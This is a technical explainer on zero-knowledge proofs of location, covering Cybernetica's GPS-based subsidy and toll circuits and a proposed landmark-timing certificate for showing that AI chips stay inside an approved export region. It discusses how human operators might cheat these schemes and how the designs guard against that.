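Suppose a circle has its center at (120, 80) and a radius of 50, all in kilometers, so the squared radius is 2,500. A car drives from A at (150, 110) through B at (154, 113) to C at (162, 119). Its squared distance from the center is 30² + 30² = 1,800 at A and 34² + 33² = 2,245 at B, so both points are inside the circle. At C it is 42² + 39² = 3,285, so C is outside.

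Here the owner may drive abroad, so a point outside the region can't make the proof fail the way it did in the polygon tests. Instead, the circuit computes a bit for each point, which stays hidden from the office. The bit is 1 if at least one of the five circles contains the point and 0 if none does.

The circuit then computes the distance *d* between each pair of neighboring points. As in the H3 circuit, the prover supplies the square root as a hint, and two range checks show that it is neither too large nor too small. The circuit always adds *d* to the total distance, but adds it to the distance in Estonia only if both points are inside. A circuit can't skip a step depending on hidden data, so it multiplies *d* by the two points' bits and adds the result. In the example, A and B are 5 km apart and both have the bit 1, so the circuit adds 5 km to the distance in Estonia. B and C are 10 km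 apart, but C has the bit 0, so the circuit adds 0 km to that distance. The total is 15 km, of which 5 km count as Estonian.

At the end the circuit checks the rule, written without a division:

total ≥ 80,000 km

100 × distance in Estonia ≥ 80 × total

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the circuit could be smaller if it checked the square root from one side only. An owner who wants to show a high mileage has no reason to enter a *d* that is too small. That holds if the rule only counts kilometers inside the circles, but the actual subsidy needs both sides of the check because its 80% condition gives owners a reason to understate the distance they drove abroad. If a car covered 80,000 km in Estonia and 80,000 km abroad, entering zero for every stretch abroad would raise the Estonian share from 50% to 100%.

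Testing whether a point lies in a circle takes two multiplications and one comparison, so testing all five circles should need about as many constraints as a single edge in Babel and Sedlmeir's polygon circuit. But circles fit a border badly. Where a circle reaches across the border, driving in Latvia or Russia counts as Estonian, and driving in parts of Estonia that the circles miss counts as foreign. Estonia's long coast helps, because a circle can extend over the sea without including any roads.

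These errors are tolerable for a subsidy because a few misplaced kilometers rarely change whether a driver reaches 80%. The paper acknowledges that a valid claim could still fail this way, but it does not address disputes. Stretches that cross the edge of a circle, like the one from B to C, count entirely as foreign, but a car at 90 km/h covers only 750 meters between readings.

A chip in a data center has one position, and the answer for it is either right or wrong. To avoid approving positions abroad, a regulator would have to keep every circle clear of foreign land, which leaves parts of the approved country uncovered. In a square country, the largest circle that fits covers only 79% of the territory. Circles could work for a chip deep inside a large country, but near a border, as in Johor, a polygon or a list of cells would be much better.

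### Triangles along a highway

Cybernetica built another version for road tolls, in which the owner proves that the car drove no more than a certain distance on taxed highways. The tax office learns which mileage bracket applies but not where or when the car was on the road. Circles would follow a highway poorly, so Cybernetica covered the surrounding land with triangles and left out a strip along the road. For the 179 km between Tallinn and Tartu, it used 248 triangles, which follow the road to within 50 meters. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the circles around Estonia.

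The phone finds the right triangle outside the circuit and enters its number as a private input, because testing every point against all 248 triangles would be slow. To fetch the triangle's corners without revealing its number, the circuit uses 248 hidden bits, one per triangle. Constraints force each bit to be 0 or 1 and the bits to sum to 1, so exactly one triangle is selected. The circuit multiplies each triangle's corners by its bit and adds the results, leaving only the selected triangle's corners. This is a working example of the hidden OR that a zkLocus-style proof over many triangles would need.

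To show that the point is in the chosen triangle, the phone supplies three weights, one for each corner. They add up to twice the triangle's area, and the average of the corners with these weights must be the point itself. If all three weights are zero or more, the point is inside. For the earlier triangle with corners at (0, 0), (8, 2) and (3, 9), twice the area is 66. The weights for the point (4, 4) are 18, 24 and 24, the same values that the edge test gave, in a different order. The circuit checks the horizontal coordinate as

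18 × 0 + 24 × 8 + 24 × 3 = 66 × 4

and the vertical one in the same way. An owner who picks the wrong triangle gains nothing, because the point then counts as being on the highway and the tax goes up.

The running time still grows in proportion to the number of triangles, since the circuit goes through the whole list of corners. But this step takes little computation, and with many shapes the triangle version tests points faster than the circle version. A regulator whose approved region has a detailed border could use the same method.

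### Running times

Unlike SNARKs, Cybernetica's proofs are interactive, so the phone and the office's server exchange messages until the proof is complete. Cybernetica developed the technology in SIEVE, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. DARPA (2019) explained that existing proofs were optimized for short messages and quick checking, and did not necessarily scale to the highly complex statements that the military might want to prove.

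Bogdanov and colleagues tested lists of 200 points (a long trip), 3,600 points (a month) and 43,800 points (a year). The verifier was a server with two Intel Xeon processors. The provers were a ThinkPad laptop, a Raspberry Pi 4 (a cheap single-board computer) and a Google Pixel 5a phone. Most tests used Diet Mac'n'Cheese, the proof software from Galois, and some used an alternative, emp-zk. The table gives times in seconds, averaged over ten runs. The Diet Mac'n'Cheese times are for a fast network.

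| Proof | Points | Laptop | Raspberry Pi | Phone | Laptop with emp-zk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy, trip | 200 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| Subsidy, month | 3,600 | 21.0 | 47.3 | 127.9 | 172.6 |
| Subsidy, year | 43,800 | 143.9 | 1,229 | 1,724 | 2,131 |
| Highway, trip | 200 | 11.9 | 25.6 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Highway, month | 3,600 | 81.8 | 323.6 | 369.4 | 293.7 |
| Highway, year | 43,800 | 1,052 | no result | no result | 3,566 |

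According to the paper's summary, a yearly proof takes roughly 36 minutes for the subsidy and 59 for the highway tax. These figures are for emp-zk, and they make the system look slower than it is. With Diet Mac'n'Cheese, the same laptop needs 2.4 minutes for the subsidy and about 18 for the highway tax. The authors caution that the comparison is slightly unfair because they had integrated Diet Mac'n'Cheese better.

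On the laptop, each additional point adds only about 3 milliseconds to the subsidy proof, which covers its share of the hashing, the five circle tests and the square root. Every proof also has a fixed overhead of nearly six seconds, so a proof about a single position would take many times longer than the 0.32 seconds that Ernstberger and colleagues report for their H3 circuit.

A slow connection also adds time, because the two sides have to wait for each other's messages. With a delay of 200 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 10 megabits per second, the laptop's time rose from 6.5 to 40 seconds for a trip and from 144 to 246 seconds for a year. The paper doesn't report how much data the two sides exchanged, but at that bandwidth at most about 300 MB could have passed in each direction in 246 seconds, compared with about 200 bytes for a Groth16 proof.

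Another drawback of interaction for chips is that a regulator could not use the proof to convince anyone else, such as a court or a partner government, because the verifier in protocols of this type holds a secret that would let it fake the whole conversation. The regulator would also need a server online for every proof, which is awkward with many thousands of chips. But the method of signing a hash and proving a statement about the hidden list works equally well with a SNARK, and the developers expect non-interactive proofs to reduce the running times further.

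### The drive to the Capitol

Baron (2023), a DARPA program manager, presented the design before the paper did, in the March 2023 slides *I Was Told There Would be Blockchain*, with a Raspberry Pi as the tracker. In his version the phone's proof covers the signature, whereas the later version leaves the verifier to check it.

That November, DARPA invited Cybernetica to show the prototype at the Pentagon. Two of its researchers took the tracker on a drive from Arlington County, Virginia, to the Capitol in Washington, D.C. According to Bogdanov, in *I was in town, but you won’t know where or when*, they then proved they had driven at least 3 miles in Arlington and less in Washington. Cybernetica says the server that received the proof did not receive the coordinates.

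The drive shows that a tracker, a phone and a server can complete such a proof with real GPS data. It did not test security, because the people carrying the tracker had no reason to cheat. Cybernetica said at the time that the technology was not ready for immediate deployment. The company has since released its programming tools as open source, and *New open-source toolkit for zero knowledge proofs in e-governance released* suggests low-emission zones as another use. According to the 2025 paper, commercial systems should arrive within three to five years if someone pays for them. In *Vehicle taxation and subsidies without nation-scale surveillance* (May 2026), Cybernetica still presented the subsidy as an example of what governments could do.

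### What the signature cannot guarantee

The tracker's signature shows that the tracker produced the list, but not that it was in the car. An owner could take it out before driving abroad, or put it in a friend's car to collect Estonian kilometers. In the toll version, the owner could leave it at home. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that nobody can remove the device without leaving traces, and also suggest secure mounting or regular inspections. The tracker would also have to distinguish driving from being carried on a truck or a ferry.

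The scheme also assumes that the tracker measures correctly. A badly calibrated device would misstate the mileage even if everyone were honest. An owner with a radio transmitter could also feed false GPS signals to a working tracker, which would sign the false positions. The paper's formal security analysis doesn't cover this, because it assumes the tracker receives the correct coordinates. In that analysis, an attacker can take over the phone or the office's server, but not the tracker.

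The prototype's Raspberry Pi had none of the necessary protection. According to the paper, commercial trackers already offer some of it, such as sealed cases, secure key storage and tamper alarms.

Owners might also leave trips out. If the tracker signed each trip separately, an owner could submit only the Estonian ones, and every signature would still be valid. In the formal model, the tracker prevents this by signing one list of every point since it was switched on. A system that signed trips separately would need serial numbers so the office could notice gaps.

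Finally, the circuit has to be right. Cybernetica writes its circuits in its own programming language, which separates the data that only the prover may see from the data that both sides see. Bogdanov, Jääger and colleagues (2022) explain in *ZK-SecreC* that the language strictly enforces this separation, so a programmer can't leak private data by accident. But the language does little to ensure that the circuit contains all the checks it needs. A programmer could still forget a range check, as in the prototype that Ootani examined.

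### A moving car and a stationary chip

*Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) names proving that a GPU is in a US data center as one use for private location proofs. Cybernetica's system appears to be the closest precedent anyone has built for a proof over latency records. The Bavarian ID card also ties a hidden position to a signature, but that position is an address in an official document. In Cybernetica's system, a device takes and signs a measurement, and the proof applies a geographic rule to the measurement without revealing it. A chip version would replace the GPS points with signed timings.

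The subsidy office sees the hash of the list, which would not be safe for chips. Bogdanov and colleagues presume that revealing the hash does little harm to privacy, and for a year of driving they are right, because nobody could guess 43,800 points exactly. But a chip's list might contain a single point, which a regulator could find by hashing every square meter of every known data center in the country. To prevent this, the signed data would have to include a long random number, as a commitment does. Wu and colleagues already include a random number in their certificates.

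A stationary chip reports the same position every time, so an old signed position looks just like a new one. An operator could collect signed positions in Malaysia for a week, ship the chip abroad and then submit the old positions one by one. A nonce from the regulator, signed with each position, would prevent this.

The tracker records the car's whole journey, but a regulator would probably check a chip only now and then, so the chip could be elsewhere between checks. This matters less than it would for a car, because moving a server abroad and back takes days rather than hours, and the operator loses computing time while the server is in transit. A few checks a week at unpredictable times would make such trips barely worth making.

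The tracker's key identifies only the tracker, so the verifier has to trust that the tracker is still attached to the car. A chip that signs with its own attestation key avoids this problem because there is no separate device to detach. However, without GPS reception the chip has no coordinates to sign. It can only sign replies to landmarks, and the proof circuit then has to determine from the round-trip times whether the whole feasible area lies inside the approved region.

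## From round-trip times to a region

If a chip can only sign replies to landmarks, something else must use the round-trip times to determine whether the chip is inside the approved region. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) assigns this job to hardware. The proposed design, called flexHEG, puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, trusted processor that sees all data going in and out. The device erases its signing key if anyone tries to open the enclosure.

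### A device that times its own messages

Petrie and colleagues describe the location check only in outline. With the nonce and signature that any timed exchange needs, it could work like this:

1. The device sends a nonce to a landmark and starts a timer.
2. The landmark signs the nonce and sends it back.
3. The device stops the timer, checks the signature and converts the round-trip time into a distance cap.
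4. After doing the same with other landmarks, the device works out whether it is in the allowed area and signs a statement that contains only this answer.

Because the timer is in the device, the landmark never receives the round-trip time, and it doesn't need to identify the device. The regulator receives a signed verdict that the device is in an allowed area, but no measurement, not even a rough one. This is an alternative to a zero-knowledge proof, which would also hide the measurement but wouldn't require the regulator to trust the device's calculation.

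Anonymous requests also make it harder to single out a device and disable it. Petrie and colleagues consider devices that restrict themselves when they cannot confirm their location. Whoever runs the landmarks could disable one of these devices by ignoring its requests, if they could identify it. They could still refuse all anonymous requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could also trust landmarks run by several different states.

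This design's weak point is the clock. If the operator slows the device's clock to half speed, an 8-millisecond round trip is measured as 4 milliseconds, and the distance cap is half what it should be. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the features the trusted processor should ideally have. The device only needs to measure intervals, not know the time of day, but the component that sets the clock's pace would also have to be inside the enclosure.

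According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), adding location checks to a working flexHEG device would probably be easy and take less than a year, but building the enclosure is hard.

### When the landmark holds the clock

Most other proposals put the timer in the landmark, so the chip needs no trustworthy clock. IAPS suggests this as a fallback if secure timekeeping on the chip proves too difficult. Existing chips can take part after a firmware update. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100, and puts the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Neither kind of timing works while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse.

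The landmark learns the round-trip time and therefore a maximum distance to the chip, which reduces privacy. Petrie and colleagues point out that the device can limit this loss by delaying its reply until the measurement only just confirms that the chip is inside the region.

Suppose a landmark is 300 km from the nearest border, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds or less shows that a chip is on the landmark's side. A round trip of 0.6 milliseconds would place the chip within 90 km of the landmark. If the chip waits another 1.4 milliseconds before replying, the round trip shows only that it is within 300 km. If every chip delays its reply so that the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, a chip beside the landmark gives the same measurement as one 150 km away.

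An operator could add such a delay in its own network without special hardware. But it has to know how long the real round trip takes and leave some room for congestion, because a reply after 2.1 milliseconds would fail the test.

Padding the times to hide a chip's position is harder with several landmarks, because each padded time still gives a circle and the circles may overlap in a small area. A regulator could publish one standard set of times for the whole region, but a chip too far from one of the landmarks could not meet that landmark's time. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the real times from the regulator without such a standard, but it cannot hide them from the landmarks.

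### Why a single point is not enough

The circuits for polygons and grid cells need a pair of coordinates, which some programs can estimate from round-trip times. *GeoFINDR* (Ider and Laurent, 2025) describes one that runs inside a rented virtual machine and pings landmarks near the machine's supposed location. The program then looks for other landmarks with similar delays and takes a weighted average of their positions. In a test with a computer south of Paris, the estimate was about 22 km off.

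An operator could prove that such an estimate lies inside Malaysia, but this wouldn't show that the chip is there, because round-trip time is only a rough guide to distance. In Ider and Laurent's own data, a round trip of about 20 milliseconds for one landmark corresponded to distances from 250 to 1,100 km.

An operator can also steer the estimated position by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites experiments in which such delays moved the estimate by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

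The proof therefore has to show that the whole feasible area, meaning every position consistent with the timings, lies inside the approved region. If it does, the chip is inside the region too, even though its exact position is unknown.

### One landmark and one comparison

With one landmark, the feasible area is a circle. The regulator publishes the distance from the landmark to the nearest point outside the approved region, and the circle lies inside the region if its radius is no larger than that distance. At the speed of light in a vacuum, each millisecond of round-trip time adds 150 km to the radius, so if the published distance is 300 km, the round trip can take at most 2 milliseconds. A circuit can test this with one range check, like the one showing that a hidden number is below 100. The border can have any shape, because the published distance already accounts for it.

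The round-trip limit depends on which countries the regulator wants to rule out. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 110 km from the nearest Indonesian island, could confirm that a chip is not in Indonesia only if the round trip took at most 0.7 milliseconds. China is about 1,900 km away, so a round trip of up to 12 milliseconds would rule it out. IAPS estimates that a few dozen landmarks worldwide would be enough for the narrower task of showing that chips are outside restricted countries.

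The assumed signal speed matters as much as the choice of border. At fiber speed, each millisecond adds only 100 km to the radius, so the landmark 300 km from the border could accept round trips of up to 3 milliseconds. But this tighter bound fails if the operator has a faster link. A chip 400 km from the landmark, possibly 100 km beyond the border, could reply by radio in about 2.7 milliseconds and pass. Some newer hollow-core fibers carry light at nearly its speed in a vacuum and would have the same effect. IAPS considers radio and satellite links possible but demanding, partly because converting the signal between fiber and radio takes time.

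Using the vacuum speed rules out this kind of cheating, but honest operators fail the test more often. IAPS estimates from a moderate number of trials with real ping times that this could happen in more than half of cases. In one of its examples, a message between a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds one way. At fiber speed, that gives a radius of 933 km, which rules out Shanghai. At vacuum speed, the radius is 1,400 km, so the test can't rule out Shanghai, which is about 1,360 km from Osaka.

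Any computing the chip does during the timed exchange also enlarges the circle, by 150 km per millisecond. The regulator could subtract the expected computing time, but then an operator who found a way to compute faster could move the chip farther away unnoticed. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) discusses this problem for a scheme that identifies the chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a key. The test takes about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who could shorten it by 1% would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip more than 4,000 km farther away. The timed part of the exchange should therefore contain as little computing as possible.

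### Several landmarks and a straight border

Several landmarks together can confirm that a chip is inside an approved region even when none of them could alone. For example, the region might lie south of a border at *y* = 200, with distances in kilometers. Landmarks at (0, 0) and (400, 0) each have a distance cap of 250 km, so the chip must be within a circle of that radius around each one. Each circle crosses the border and reaches *y* = 250, but the chip must be in both circles, and their overlap extends only as far north as *y* = 150.

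Checking only the middle of the overlap can miss that part of the overlap lies outside the border. If both caps were 290 km, the middle would still be at (200, 0), 200 km from the border, but the overlap would reach *y* = 210, which is 10 km past the border.

The circuit needs an inequality that holds only if the whole overlap is on the approved side of the border. The test below and its extensions to real borders and dishonest landmarks are original derivations and not part of any published design. The test uses a standard technique for combining quadratic inequalities.

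The chip's unknown position is *P* = (*x*, *y*), the landmarks' positions are *L*ᵢ and the distance caps are *r*ᵢ. The chip is on the approved side of the border exactly when *a*·*P* ≤ *b*, where *a*·*P* is short for *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*y*. In the example, *a* is (0, 1) and *b* is 200. |*P*| is the distance from the origin to *P*, so |*P*|² is *x*² + *y*².

For every position in the feasible area, and every landmark,

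|*P* − *L*ᵢ|² − *r*ᵢ² ≤ 0

The prover now chooses a weight *w*ᵢ for each landmark. The weights must not be negative, and their sum *W* must be positive. Multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them up gives another inequality that holds throughout the feasible area:

Σ *w*ᵢ(|*P* − *L*ᵢ|² − *r*ᵢ²) ≤ 0

Suppose the weights are such that, for every point on the map, inside the feasible area or not,

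*a*·*P* − *b* ≤ Σ *w*ᵢ(|*P* − *L*ᵢ|² − *r*ᵢ²)

In the feasible area, the right side is zero or less, so *a*·*P* is at most *b* and the whole area is on the approved side.

It remains to check this last inequality for all points at once. Moving everything to one side and multiplying out gives

*W*|*P*|² − (2Σ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ + *a*)·*P* + Σ *w*ᵢ(|*L*ᵢ|² − *r*ᵢ²) + *b* ≥ 0

As *P* varies, the left side forms a bowl that opens upward, with its lowest point at *P* = (2Σ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ + *a*) / 2*W*. If the inequality holds there, it holds everywhere. Inserting this point and multiplying by 4*W* gives the certificate:

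4*W*(Σ *w*ᵢ(|*L*ᵢ|² − *r*ᵢ²) + *b*) ≥ |2Σ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ + *a*|²

The unknown position has disappeared. Only the landmarks' positions, the distance caps, the weights and the border are left.

In the example, giving both landmarks a weight of 1/450 works, so *W* is 1/225. The sum on the left is (−62,500 + 97,500) / 450, or about 77.8, and adding *b* makes it 277.8. Multiplying by 4*W* gives about 4.94. On the right, 2Σ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ + *a* is about (1.78, 1), and its square is about 4.16. Since 4.94 is larger, the certificate is valid. A circuit would avoid the fractions by multiplying both sides by 450², which gives 1,000,000 ≥ 842,500.

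There is a simple picture behind this. With equal weights, adding the inequalities for the two circles gives

(*x* − 200)² + *y*² ≤ 150²

This is a circle centered on the midpoint between the landmarks, and it contains the whole overlap. The certificate shows that it stays south of the border. Changing the relative weights moves the circle along the line between the landmarks.

Any common weight between about 1/1,300 and 1/280 works in the example, and 1/600 would prove the best possible limit, *y* ≤ 150. Suitable weights always exist if the feasible area has some width and lies on the approved side. Each border line needs positive weights for at most two landmarks, because the feasible point closest to the border is either on the edge of one circle or where two circles meet.

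Extra delay still cannot make a chip look closer, because it increases *r*ᵢ, and *r*ᵢ² appears only with a minus sign on the left side. For the same reason, an operator can safely round its round-trip times up.

### The certificate in a circuit

The prover finds the weights outside the circuit and supplies them as hints. The circuit doesn't need to check that they are well chosen, because poor weights only make an honest proof fail. It must check that no weight is negative, since a negative weight would amount to assuming that the chip is outside a circle.

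Multiplying by the public landmark positions and border adds no constraints. For each landmark, the circuit squares the distance cap, multiplies the square by the weight and range-checks the weight. For each border line, it needs three more multiplications and one range check on the difference between the two sides, which has perhaps 80 bits. With five landmarks and 16-bit weights, the circuit needs fewer than 200 constraints per border line. A convex region with 50 edges would take fewer than 10,000 constraints, compared with 16,650 for Babel and Sedlmeir's test of a single point against a polygon with 50 corners. Checking signatures on the timings would add more constraints.

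One flaw remains when the circles do not overlap. The feasible area is then empty, and an empty area is inside every region. With caps of 150 km, the two circles in the example would be 100 km apart, and with large enough weights the certificate would be valid for any border.

If one chip answered honest landmarks and the distances are calculated at the vacuum speed of light, the circles must overlap, because the chip's true position is in every one. But they could have no common point if an operator copied the chip's key and had two devices answer, each near a different landmark. The circuit should therefore also require a hidden point inside all the circles, which takes one more range check per landmark.

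Ider and Laurent complain that descriptions of earlier location methods leave out what to do when the circles don't overlap. Their program searches for the best-fitting point instead. That is sensible for estimating a position, but a regulator should treat an empty overlap as a failed check.

### Borders with dents

For a convex region, the prover makes one certificate for each edge. Malaysia is not convex, and cutting it into triangles helps less than it did for a single point, because a feasible area 200 km across may be entirely inside the country without fitting into any one triangle.

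It is easier to prove that the chip is not in foreign territory. The regulator covers all such territory within reach with convex pieces, and the prover shows that the feasible area touches none of them. The feasible area is an overlap of circles, so it is convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex shapes that do not touch. For each foreign piece, the prover supplies such a line as a private input. The circuit checks that all corners of the piece are on one side and uses the certificate to show that the feasible area is on the other. Four ordinary certificates then show that the feasible area lies inside a rectangle around the country and its surroundings, which rules out the rest of the world.

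With hidden lines, the circuit must check that *W* is positive. Otherwise, a prover could set all the weights and *a* to zero and *b* to −1. Both sides of the certificate would then be zero, every foreign corner would appear to be on the far side of the "line", and the proof would be valid for a chip in Beijing. This trick fails with a public border line, because *a* is fixed and not zero.

This approach also lets the sea count as approved, which helps because Peninsular Malaysia is narrow compared with most feasible areas, and a test that allowed only Malaysian land would nearly always fail. The foreign pieces should include coastal waters, because China already has data centers under the sea. They must cover all foreign land. They may also cover some Malaysian land, although compliant chips there would then be rejected.

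### The curved Earth

The certificate assumes a flat map, and every flat map distorts distances. Where the map shrinks distances, the error is harmless because the circle on the map is larger than it needs to be. Where the map stretches them, a chip within the distance cap on the ground can be outside its circle on the map. The regulator can correct for this by enlarging every cap by the largest stretch anywhere in the area.

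The correction is small near the equator. Malaysia lies between about 1 and 7 degrees north. A map that gives each degree of longitude its length at the equator stretches east-west distances there by less than 1%, so a cap of 250 km would become 252.5 km.

For larger areas, the prover can use three-dimensional coordinates centered on the Earth instead of a map. The circles become balls and the border lines become planes, but the derivation is otherwise the same. A straight line through the ground is never longer than the route along the surface, so a ball contains every position that its distance cap allows. For a single landmark, the loss in precision is about 100 meters when the border is 300 km away and about 4 km when it is 1,000 km away.

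### Dishonest landmarks

An honest landmark's circle always contains the chip if its radius is calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum, but a hacked or bribed landmark can report any round-trip time. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) therefore enlarges the feasible area. If up to three of ten landmarks may be dishonest, the area includes every point inside at least seven of the ten circles.

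Each certificate needs at most two landmarks, so the prover can avoid applying this rule separately to all 120 ways of choosing seven landmarks out of ten. To guard against one dishonest landmark, the prover can make two certificates for the same border line that share no landmarks. The dishonest landmark can spoil only one of them, and the other is enough. Guarding against three dishonest landmarks takes four such certificates and up to eight landmarks, all of which must be close enough to be useful.

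### How small the feasible area gets in practice

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured round-trip times to rented GPU servers, mostly from the volunteer-run RIPE Atlas network. It converted these times to distances using the speed of light in fiber, and also tested 11 false locations around the world. The table shows the size of the smallest circle in each run, and its size when calculated with the speed of light in a vacuum, which is 50% larger.

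| Server | Landmarks with timings | Smallest circle, fiber speed | Smallest circle, vacuum speed | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 4,752 km | 9 of 11 |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | 447 km | 11 of 11 |
| Nvidia B200 | 169 | 79 km | 119 km | 11 of 11 |

The difference comes mainly from the distance to the nearest landmark. For the B200, the shortest round trip took 0.79 milliseconds, and all the timings together placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data center. Alpay and Alpay discarded one of the 169 landmarks because its round-trip time was impossibly short for its registered coordinates, which were probably wrong. The timed messages went to the host server, not the GPU, so these figures leave out any time a chip would need to sign its reply.

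Sheng and colleagues tried to get smaller areas by calibrating each landmark. They recorded the longest distance observed for each delay on ordinary internet connections, and used these records instead of a fixed speed to convert delays to distances. They then tested 450 network nodes in the United States, with up to 450 landmarks. For 95% of the nodes, the true position could be at most 1,000 km from the claimed one, compared with 67% when they used the fiber speed. A limit of 1,000 km would also have caught all 206 nodes they tested in neighboring countries and the Caribbean that falsely claimed to be in the United States.

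But the false claimants also used ordinary connections, and a private fiber line can be faster than the calibration assumes. IAPS estimates that leasing one from Kaliningrad to Gdansk, about 100 km away, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which the owner of a large cluster could afford. The calibrated figures are therefore too optimistic for export controls.

At the vacuum speed of light, even the B200's 119 km circle would be slightly too large for a landmark in Kuala Lumpur to rule out Indonesia by itself. No realistic timing could separate the southern edge of Johor from Singapore, but a regulator could solve that problem by approving Malaysia and Singapore together. Ruling out China from Kuala Lumpur would be far easier, because the round trip would only need to take less than about 12 milliseconds. The shortest round trips took 0.79 milliseconds for the B200 and about 3 milliseconds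 for the V100.

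## Binding the private timings to chip and landmark signatures

The region certificate shows that a set of distance caps confines a chip to the approved region, but not where those caps came from. An operator with a chip in Shanghai could enter a false round-trip time of 1 millisecond to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur and get a valid certificate. The circuit therefore also has to show that a landmark measured each round-trip time and that the right chip sent the reply.

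### What a latency record contains

Suppose the landmark holds the clock. After each timed exchange, it checks the chip's signature on the nonce, signs a latency record of the exchange and sends the record to the operator. With ordinary 256-bit keys, one possible layout is:

| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark number | 4 bytes | Points to an entry on a public list of landmark keys and positions |
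| Nonce | 32 bytes | Shows that the reply is new |
| Send time | 8 bytes | Microseconds on the landmark's clock |
| Receive time | 8 bytes | Microseconds on the same clock |
| Chip key | 64 bytes | The public half of the chip's attestation key |
| Chip's signature | 64 bytes | Covers the nonce |
| Landmark's signature | 64 bytes | Covers all the fields above |

The record contains no distance, so the circuit computes the distance cap from the send and receive times. The computation uses only whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problems of the H3 circuit. The landmark should round the send time down and the receive time up, so that rounding can only enlarge the circle.

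If the device holds the clock, as Petrie and colleagues propose, the landmark signs only the nonce and the device signs the times.

### The full statement

The public inputs, which the regulator sees, are:

- the approved region, described by its border lines or by the corners of the surrounding foreign territory
- the root of a Merkle tree of approved landmarks, in which each entry contains a landmark's number, public key and position
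- the chip's public key, or the root of a list of approved chips
- the start and end of a time window
- a nonce from the regulator, so that the operator can't reuse a proof made for an earlier request

The private inputs are the latency records, the landmarks' entries with the hashes that link them to the root, and the hidden values of the region certificate. With three records, the operator proves that it knows private inputs that meet six conditions:

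1. Each record names a landmark on the list, and that landmark's signature on the record is valid.
2. The chip's signature on each nonce is valid.
3. All three records contain the same chip key, and it belongs to the chip the regulator asked about.
4. All the send and receive times fall within the time window.
5. Each distance cap is at least 150 meters for every microsecond between sending and receiving.
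6. The circles with these caps have a common point, and their overlap lies inside the approved region.

Hiding the landmarks makes the region certificate slightly larger. Because their positions are now private, multiplying them by the weights adds two constraints for each pair of landmark and border line, or 300 for three landmarks and a border with 50 lines.

The operator could also hide which chip a proof is about by showing only that the chip's key is on the approved list. This would be a poor choice for export controls, because an operator that bought 5,000 chips could leave one in Malaysia and use it to make all 5,000 proofs, unless it also had to prove that the keys were all different. The chip's key can be public, since the regulator usually knows who bought which chip and the operator only needs to keep the address secret.

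### Why all records must name the same chip and time window

In the earlier map, the approved region lies south of a border at *y* = 200, and the landmarks are at (0, 0) and (400, 0). If both distance caps are 250 km, the circles overlap only south of *y* = 150, so the certificate is valid.

Now suppose the operator has two chips, both north of the border, at (0, 240) and (400, 240). Each chip answers only the landmark directly south of it, 240 km away, and gets a cap of 250 km. If the records are allowed to name different chips, they produce exactly the same certificate, even though both chips are outside the region. The check for a common point doesn't help, because the circles overlap. Requiring the same chip key in both records stops this. The chip at (0, 240) is 466 km from the other landmark, so it can't get a cap of 250 km there.

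A single chip could achieve the same result by moving. It could answer one landmark on Monday from (0, 240) and the other on Wednesday from (400, 240). Requiring both answers within a few minutes prevents this, because nobody can shut down a server, drive it 400 km and restart it that quickly. The landmarks' clocks only have to agree to within a few seconds, since each round-trip time comes from a single clock. But if the operator could copy the chip's key, two machines could answer within the same minute and the two-chip trick would work again.

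### Why leaving out records does not help

The regulator sees a proof based on the records the operator picked, and the operator may have many others. Letting the operator choose is harmless with distance caps, but it would be dangerous in the Estonian subsidy scheme, because the operator could raise the domestic share by leaving out foreign trips.

An honest landmark's circle always contains the chip's true position, so the overlap of any selection of such circles does too. If the chip is outside the approved region, every such overlap includes a point outside the region, and no selection of records can give a valid certificate. Leaving out a record removes a circle, which can only enlarge the overlap or leave it unchanged.

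An honest operator can repeat each exchange a hundred times and keep only the fastest reply, to avoid the effects of congestion. The regulator doesn't need serial numbers or a count of the exchanges.

This argument works only if the timings are used only as upper limits. Ider and Laurent's program estimates a position from a weighted average of several landmarks, so omitting some landmarks would move the estimate. The same problem would arise if a regulator treated slow replies as evidence that a chip is far away, because the operator would not submit them.

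The scheme also assumes that the landmarks make no mistakes. An operator who wanted to cheat would pick a landmark with impossible timings, like the one that Alpay and Alpay discarded. If a clock error made a landmark record a time that was far too short once in a million exchanges, an operator could run several million and submit only the faulty record. Landmarks should therefore limit attempts per chip, and the regulator could require two certificates that share no landmarks.

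An operator can also hide a copied key by leaving out records. If two machines in different countries use the same key, some of their records will give circles that don't overlap, but the operator won't submit those together. The regulator could make this harder by choosing the landmarks itself, at random, for each request.

### Checking ordinary signatures in the circuit

The most direct way to enforce the conditions is to check every signature inside the circuit. The regulator then sees only the public inputs and doesn't learn which landmarks took part, how long the replies took or what the chip signed.

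The obstacle has been the amount of computation required. Ernstberger and colleagues give a figure of 4 million constraints for checking one signature made with ECDSA, one of the most widely used signature schemes, on the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses.

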